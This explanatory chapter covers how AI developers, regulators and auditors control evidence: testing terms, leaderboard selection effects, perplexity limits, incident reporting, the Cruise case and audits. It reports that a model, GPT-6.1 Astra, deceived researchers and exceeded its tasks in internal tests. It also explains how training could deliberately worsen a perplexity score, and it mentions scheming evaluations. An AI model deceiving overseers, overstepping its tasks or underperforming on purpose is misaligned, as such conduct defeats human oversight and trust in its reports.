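Between them, nine outside organisations tested GPT-5 for hazards including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, sabotage and the automation of AI research. Not every developer covers as much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices, describes "gaping holes" in the dangerous-capability tests of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research.

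The developer also decides what score would be alarming. The index faults several leading companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for safety frameworks that sometimes lack numerical thresholds. If a company promises to act only if a model gives "significant" help to an attacker, it can decide what counts as significant after seeing the result. At xAI, according to the index, no procedure tied release decisions to breached thresholds, so even a clear threshold would not have bound the company.

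OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, and later gave them the final launch candidates. xAI told the institute that the released version of its Grok 4 model was the one that had gone through the final round of safety tests.

Testers can examine a model with its safeguards on or off. Between them, the outside testers of GPT-5 had access to the model with the filters an ordinary user meets, the model without those filters, and a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Tests with the filters on show what a typical user could get the product to do, while tests of the helpful-only version show what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. A very dangerous model can score low with its filters on, so a system card needs to state which version produced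 each score.

Results also depend on how hard the tester tries to draw out a model's abilities, which specialists call *elicitation*. A tester can write better prompts, give the model software tools, train it further for the task or let it try many times. A model with a 5% chance of breaking into a computer on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. A developer advertising its model's coding ability has a reason to allow many attempts, but on a test of dangerous ability, fewer attempts make the model look safer. The index grades elicitation separately and credits Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

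### The terms outside testers get

An outside tester has some independence from the developer but usually needs its permission to see an unreleased model. The terms for models from 2025 varied considerably:

| Company and model | Access before release | Longest continuous access | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshots | Not given | After company review, with possible redactions |
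| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Early checkpoints and launch candidates, with and without safeguards | Two to three weeks | With prior approval, except for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A preview version without filters | Three to five weeks | Google DeepMind's own staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | A helpful-only version | More than five weeks | After company review, with possible redactions |
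| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A helpful-only version | Not given | After release, without approval |

The institute's comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The times in the table are the longest any tester got, so others may have had less. Google DeepMind and xAI also capped the number of questions testers could ask the model, while Z.ai, a Chinese developer, set no cap.

Two or three weeks may be enough to run a prepared set of questions, but that leaves little time to investigate a surprising result or to repeat the work if a new checkpoint arrives halfway through. Long access does not make up for narrow testing, however. xAI reported the longest access in the comparison but got a D− for risk assessment in the 2026 index, a grade that covers six aspects of testing. OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, partly for the breadth of its outside testing.

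OpenAI's testers signed confidentiality agreements. OpenAI reviews their work before release and can refuse to approve it, so when a tester publishes nothing, it is hard to tell whether the tester found nothing or OpenAI objected. The review can protect legitimate secrets, such as how a filter works. It also doesn't always prevent full disclosure, since METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published its full report on GPT-5.

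OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into the system card. It shows testers its summary of their findings so that they can check the facts, and it publishes excerpts that both sides have agreed on or written together. Testers can therefore correct factual errors, but they cannot require OpenAI to include an unwelcome finding.

OpenAI also told the institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after its staff had begun using the model widely. Tests that finish this late can still inform the decision to sell a model, but not the decision to use it inside the company. xAI and Z.ai reported finishing their outside tests before broad internal use.

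### The Leaderboard Illusion

Developers can also decide what to enter in public rankings. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, opened in 2023 and became the main leaderboard for chatbots. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these contests, or "battles", into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use in sport. It gives each model a strength π, so that:

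chance that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two battles in three. The method assumes that the recorded battles are an unbiased sample of how each model performs.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with data on two million battles and an audit of 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Arena let providers test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

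Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in one month before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

Arena also showed voters some providers' models far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 publicly downloadable models together received about 30%.

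The more battles a developer's models appear in, the more voter questions it can collect for training. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of contests against a rival model on 500 Arena questions. The copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, which suggests that the models had mostly learned to handle Arena's kind of question. Another AI model judged the contests, so the trial did not measure how human voters would have responded.

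Arena had also stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although its public list of retired models named only 47. Retirement can distort a ranking because voters' questions change. If voters begin to ask more questions in Russian, a model that is good at Russian will gain only if it is still being shown.

In another trial, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company that could enter both copies and publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. The researchers also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

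### Why the best of several scores is too high

If a developer enters ten equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, luck inflates that score just as it did the best of ten test scores in the earlier example. With bell-curve errors, the average excess is again about 1.5 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the random error). If the margins in the Aya trial are the usual 95% intervals, one standard error was about 11 points, which gives the following excesses:

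| Identical variants entered | Expected excess in standard errors | Expected excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The excess grows slowly after the first few entries, so a limit of ten variants, for example, would remove less of it than one might expect. Collecting more votes reduces it faster, because quadrupling the votes halves the standard error.

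In practice, variants also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score will tend to be a better model as well as a luckier one. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena disputed much of this. It replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter several, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also objected that "open" models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. That disagreement is mostly about definitions, because Singh and colleagues' lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models that are free to download but not fully open-source brings their own total to nearly 39%.

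The more important dispute is about the size of the selection effect. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the paper's simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. Arena ran its own simulation with identical entries and found an excess of about 11 points for the best of 50 after 3,000 votes. That is under half the 25 points in the table above and implies a standard error of about 5 points, as expected with more votes.

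Arena added that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. The developer chose the variant because its early votes were lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to later votes. If Arena pooled 2,000 early votes with 2,000 new ones, the excess would roughly halve, and with 18,000 new ones it would fall to about a tenth. When variants truly differ, Arena considers helping developers find the best one part of a benchmark's job.

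This answers the statistical complaint well, but it does not give the public the missing scores. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that Arena's first response had skipped the most interesting point. In Willison's view, letting companies submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw those that do poorly encourages them to game the system and hides useful evidence of how good they are at building models.

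The model that voters prefer may also differ from the one that the developer releases. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and Arena had to add the downloadable version separately. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised. Collecting new votes would not have solved this problem, because voters may really have preferred the customised model.

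Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive if voters tested the model anonymously before its release. A provider that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at a time, for example to three.

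### The dispute over perplexity

A company on a leaderboard wants its model to look capable, but an agreement among companies to limit their models' capabilities would give each a reason to make its model look weaker. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure for such limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

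A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To get its log-perplexity on a text of n tokens, take the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (sum of ln p over all n tokens)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Developers measure perplexity after *pretraining*, when a model learns from a huge body of text. They then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for doing tasks well.

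Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Such limits would need an agreed method of measurement. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. The test text came from OpenAI's private code, which helps keep the test out of the training data but prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement unless OpenAI lets them.

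How a model splits text into tokens also affects its log-perplexity per token. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a word equally well but one splits it into twice as many tokens, that model's log-perplexity per token is half as high. Comparing per-token values would therefore put Anthropic's models closer to the limit than they should be. Measuring per character would avoid this.

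Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks, which a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out in detail:

- Perplexity misses progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result, but Anthropic's internal measure of general ability put them at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 yet scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the less capable model first.
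- Developers could game it. By adjusting its training, a company could worsen the perplexity figure without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also considered the measure gameable, and noted that a model could be very capable without using the letter Z. Suppose a developer trained a model to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one half. Its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.13, undoing about ten months of measured progress at the 2026 rate, but the model could remain just as useful for nearly everything else.

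Training a model to score badly is closer to Goodhart's law than to coverage control, because the developer changes the model to suit the measure. Choosing the test text, or which of several checkpoints to measure, would be coverage control. If an outside body held a fixed text, the developer could not choose the text but could still use the trick with the letter Z.

Even an honest measurement would have limits. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined models that anyone can download and estimated that ability at a fixed perplexity rose over time about 52% as fast as the ability of the best such models. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

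The two companies disagree less than the criticism suggests. Pachocki had already said that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses advances outside pretraining, and had proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan would keep perplexity but add measures of a finished model's ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The claim that companies would game perplexity is still a prediction, because there is no agreed limit yet that would give them a reason to.

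### How developers have used their discretion

Developers have discretion over coverage, as their own survey answers and Arena's written rules show. There is much less evidence that they have used it to mislead. The best-documented example here is Meta, which tried many variants before releasing Llama 4 and entered one it had tuned for Arena's voters. But Arena allowed private testing, and companies routinely try several versions of a product to see which one people like.

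There is even less evidence about safety tests. An early checkpoint may be the only one ready when a tester is available, and a company may leave a hazard untested because it lacks the staff. Economists could compare readings from American air monitors with satellite data and pollution alerts, but outsiders seldom have another source of evidence when a developer did not run a test and they could not use the model themselves.

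OpenAI has also acted on unfavourable results. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. In internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar".

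OpenAI gave up a planned product launch when it could have skipped the tests for deception or set a more lenient standard. This is evidence that at least some of its testing was meant to find problems. It is weaker evidence of OpenAI's willingness to disclose results, because the company confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. A developer needs accurate tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, but that gives it no reason to publish every result.

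## What AI companies and users decide when systems are in use

Tests before release cover situations that testers thought to set up. After release, people use a model in ways its developer never planned, and records of that use could show an overseer what the tests missed. But the companies that run and use the model keep most of those records and largely decide what goes into them.

### Logs, reviews and incident reports

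Monitoring after release usually has three parts. A *usage log* stores what people asked a model to do and what it did, along with details such as the time, account and model version. In *automated review*, software (often another AI model) scans this activity for signs of misuse or malfunction, and staff read some of what it flags. An *incident report* describes a harmful event to someone outside the company, such as a regulator.

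Suppose a model does something harmful in 100 out of a million conversations. If its developer logs 80% of conversations, and harm is equally common in the rest, the logs contain 80 of the harmful ones. Automated review catches half of those, or 40. If staff decide that only ten are serious enough to count as incidents, the overseer hears about ten. Another company with an identical model might log everything, catch half of the harmful conversations and report them all. The overseer would receive 50 reports, and that company's model would look five times as dangerous.

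Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against comparing companies' own figures, because differences may partly reflect what each company logs, how it defines an event and how it handles missing information. They still see value in this data, since the operator of a system often has the fullest record of how much people used it and what happened when it failed. They ask for openness about definitions and assumptions.

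How long a company keeps its logs also limits what investigators can check. If it deletes them after 30 days and a fraud comes to light after 90, investigators can no longer check whether the model helped. Some developers agree not to keep the conversations of certain business customers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to ask for this, and software can still scan the conversations as they happen, but the developer cannot search them later when a new kind of misuse becomes known. The overseer then has to rely on the customer's own logs, if the customer kept any. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no logs of that use.

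California and the European Union only recently began requiring AI developers to report some serious incidents. Self-driving cars have a much longer reporting history.

### What counts as a disengagement

In 2014 California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every "disengagement", which is when the system switches off because it has detected a failure, or when "safe operation" requires the test driver to take "immediate manual control". *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing self-driving data, points out that the state did not define "safe operation" or say how quick "immediate" was. Each company therefore had to judge which takeovers safety had required.

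Apple changed its approach partway through its first report. Until June 2018 it counted every takeover by a driver and every shutdown by the software. From July it reported only "Important Disengagements", which might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* gives the figures:

| Period | Miles driven | Events reported | Rate |
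|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | About 3 per mile |
| July to November 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | About 1 every 2,005 miles |

The reported rate fell by a factor of about 6,200. Apple's cars may have improved, but the new definition must account for most of such a sudden fall. Apple explained the change in a letter to the state, so this was not deception. But because Apple stopped reporting the old count, readers cannot tell how much the cars improved.

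The old count of disengagements also had problems. Apple told its drivers to take over whenever they met an emergency vehicle, a construction zone or an unexpected object. A company that told its drivers to wait longer would have reported fewer disengagements while running riskier tests. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) noted that companies' figures were hard to compare without a common standard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary, and that rates may fall simply because drivers come to trust a car more.

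The reports also left out simulations, driving on private roads and testing in other states, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit either, so the requirement ended when they moved from testing to regular service. The department said it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, though news coverage had ranked Apple's system as possibly the worst in the state.

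On 28 April 2026 California adopted new rules that drop disengagement reports. The California DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that the reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. It says the old requirement covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode", even a routine one, which is broader than the definition that *Mutual Benefit* quotes. Companies that left out unnecessary takeovers were therefore under-reporting by the department's definition, but they may have been following the rule under the narrower one.

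The new measures leave companies different amounts of discretion. Companies must report the miles they drive and any hard braking. Braking counts as hard if, on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour, the car slows at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. Two companies with the same sensor data should get the same count. Police officers can issue notices when a self-driving car breaks traffic law, which gives the state a source of data that the company doesn't control. But a company still has to judge whether a takeover followed a "system failure", meaning a malfunction that stopped the system from driving reliably. The department adopted this measure after commenters argued that it would avoid over-reporting routine events.

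Sweden lets companies decide even more. *Mutual Benefit* reports that companies applying for a trial there propose their own safety criteria. They must report incidents, but they have a year to do so, and they choose which data are relevant.

### Federal crash reports and the 2025 changes

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies it names to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays fully attentive. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot avoid reporting it because the system switched off at the last moment.

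Companies have less room to interpret "crash" than "disengagement". Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, alleged injury or damage is enough for an impact to count as a crash. The duty to report begins when a company hears of a qualifying crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

A company cannot report a crash it never hears about. Some cars automatically send detailed data to the manufacturer after a crash, while others send little or nothing. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, who may not tell the manufacturer that they crashed or that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the data, warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. This gives manufacturers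 a reason not to improve those links, although NHTSA does not allege that any has held back for that reason.

The order took its current form in June 2025. The main changes were:

- Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. The earlier deadline was one day, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).
- For less serious crashes involving self-driving cars, the order now sets a damage threshold of $1,000, with exceptions such as crashes in which no other vehicle was involved.
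- When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle or its equipment, usually only one must report, unless another has materially different information.
- A company with no reportable crashes in a month no longer has to file a report saying so.

NHTSA wanted to reduce paperwork and duplicate reports, which can make one crash look like several. But the last two changes also removed checks. Two reports on the same crash could expose an omission in either one, and NHTSA could punish a company for falsely reporting that it had no crashes. Now a month without reports may mean that the company had no crashes, didn't hear about the ones it had, or failed to report one. Failing to report is still a violation, with a penalty of up to $27,874 a day and a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

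Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without them, a reader might learn that a car hit a cyclist on a wet road, but not how it happened or whether the system was meant to work in the rain. NHTSA still sees all three items, and they stay confidential while its chief counsel decides whether the request is justified.

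The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars drive. A company with 40 crashes in 20 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with ten crashes in 2 million miles, but the federal data show only that the first had four times as many crashes. Lin and colleagues describe a study that avoided this problem by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless trips by Waymo, a robotaxi company, with estimates for human drivers. The study depended on mileage data from Waymo that public crash databases could not have supplied. Outsiders may therefore need a company's help to calculate its crash rate.

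### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told the authorities about an accident in which its driverless car hit and dragged a woman. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California utilities commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the day after the accident. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video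 and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. Journalists got a clip that ended just before the car hit the woman. Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting media reports that their car had caused the accident.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA, although the report was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash. It sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, and it omitted the dragging again in a second report ten days after the crash. It included the dragging in an update the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

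Choosing where to end a video clip is a coverage decision, and every frame of Cruise's clip was genuine. The written report was different because NHTSA had specified what it must contain, so leaving out the dragging made the report false and allowed prosecutors to bring a criminal charge. If NHTSA had asked only for "relevant details", Cruise could have argued that it had complied.

The authorities imposed several penalties:

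| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 |
| NHTSA | Civil penalty of $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors in San Francisco | Criminal fine of $500,000 and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Fine of $112,500 |

These sums come to about $2.1 million. Losing the permit probably cost Cruise much more. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned and it laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Poor disclosure was only part of the reason for these troubles, because California regulators also said the cars endangered the public, as Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported for the Associated Press.

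It is less clear whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deceit but criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure, according to Fortune (2024). The firm had not interviewed the regulators, and it could not establish which video the state's motor vehicle department saw. Cruise's staff had also shown the full video to the city's police, fire and transport agencies and discussed the dragging with them, which suggests they were not trying to hide it from every authority. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

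The state motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. If Cruise had dealt with only one regulator, the omission might have lasted longer. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that imposed the $1.5 million penalty, Cruise said it had checked all its earlier crash reports and added necessary details about the automated system to four of them.

### Employers who decide whether a law applies

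Organisations that buy AI systems also make coverage decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit each year for certain software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

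The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this test, so two employers can use the same software and only one of them be covered, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score.

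In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit online might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not cover its software, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have published an audit that the students missed, or be hiding one. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, where an investigator can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such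 tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Adverse inference works poorly here because a job applicant doesn't know whether an employer has an audit or even uses the software. Assuming the worst of every employer without a published audit would also penalise those that read applications by hand.

The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below 0.8, though most of the tools in the published audits may have been fair. Several also said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though it may have stopped using the tool.

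Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit. The law sets no minimum ratio, but publishing a low one could help applicants sue under other laws that prohibit discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore risk less by not publishing it, and one that expects a bad result may prefer not to commission an audit.

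Published audits also had gaps. Auditors are allowed to leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. This removed 20% of the possible ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups, so the audits offer little protection to the smallest groups.

The city's enforcement depended on complaints, which applicants were poorly placed to make. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

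Checking published audits more carefully would catch faults in them but miss employers that published nothing. The department has agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their software where appropriate. That could help it judge whether an employer is right that the law doesn't apply, provided it also visits employers with no published audit. The city has a similar problem with its own use of AI. A later state audit raised concerns that the city relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

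### Internal deployment and the terms of METR's access

When an AI company uses a new model internally, outsiders may not know that it exists. They cannot try it, no customer can complain about it, and any logs belong to the company. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its internal AI activity. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring.

Earlier in the year, METR had also tried a broader arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily. The companies answered questionnaires about their internal use and monitoring of AI and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The resulting public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March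 2026)* (2026), came out in May.

The assessment covered each company's use of AI during a set period, so it could include models that were not on sale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that a METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the company's monitoring. An Anthropic employee had initiated that work separately.

METR was also freer to publish than the outside testers of GPT-5, since none of the four companies could veto its public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

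The companies still had considerable control over the evidence. Before a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then dropped out. If companies with worse evidence were more likely to leave, those that remained would look better than the industry as a whole.

METR states in its report that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is useful because METR had seen the removed material and staked its reputation on that judgment. But METR also acknowledges that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that deciding which omissions mattered was subjective. The assurance also cannot cover evidence that a company never gave METR.

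METR says it accepted these terms because it needs good relations with the companies. This need affected both the option to leave silently and how hard METR resisted redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also bars METR's staff from commenting on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Outsiders therefore cannot take METR's silence about a company as a sign that it found nothing wrong. METR stands by its conclusions but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

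## Outside auditors: who chooses them, pays them and sets their scope

METR's need for good relations with AI companies is a mild form of a common problem. In most industries, an organisation chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

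The case for outside auditors is that an organisation has a reason to make coverage decisions in its own favour, while an outsider does not. If the outsider takes the measurements or checks them, the overseer should be able to trust the result. This assumes that:

- the audited party does not choose the auditor
- the audited party does not pay the auditor or reward it in some other way
- the auditor decides what to examine, when and how
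- the auditor can see everything relevant.

Studies of pollution monitoring in India and China show what can happen when a government changes who chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors of AI companies have no fixed list of things to measure, so scope and access are harder problems for them.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced outside audits because inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured a set list of pollutants and reported to the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

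But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

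To check the auditors' reports, Duflo and colleagues had engineering colleges repeat the measurements at a sample of plants in unannounced visits called *backchecks*. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the backchecks, 59% of plants were over the limit and 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, 56% of readings were within the limits in the backchecks, compared with nearly 85% in the auditors' reports.

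The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit.
- The colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
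- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some misreporting remained. For chimney particles, auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

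About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For organic waste in water, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, while readings averaged 191 at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. The limit was 30, so such a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still break the law, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely closed plants or cut off their power unless they were far over the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

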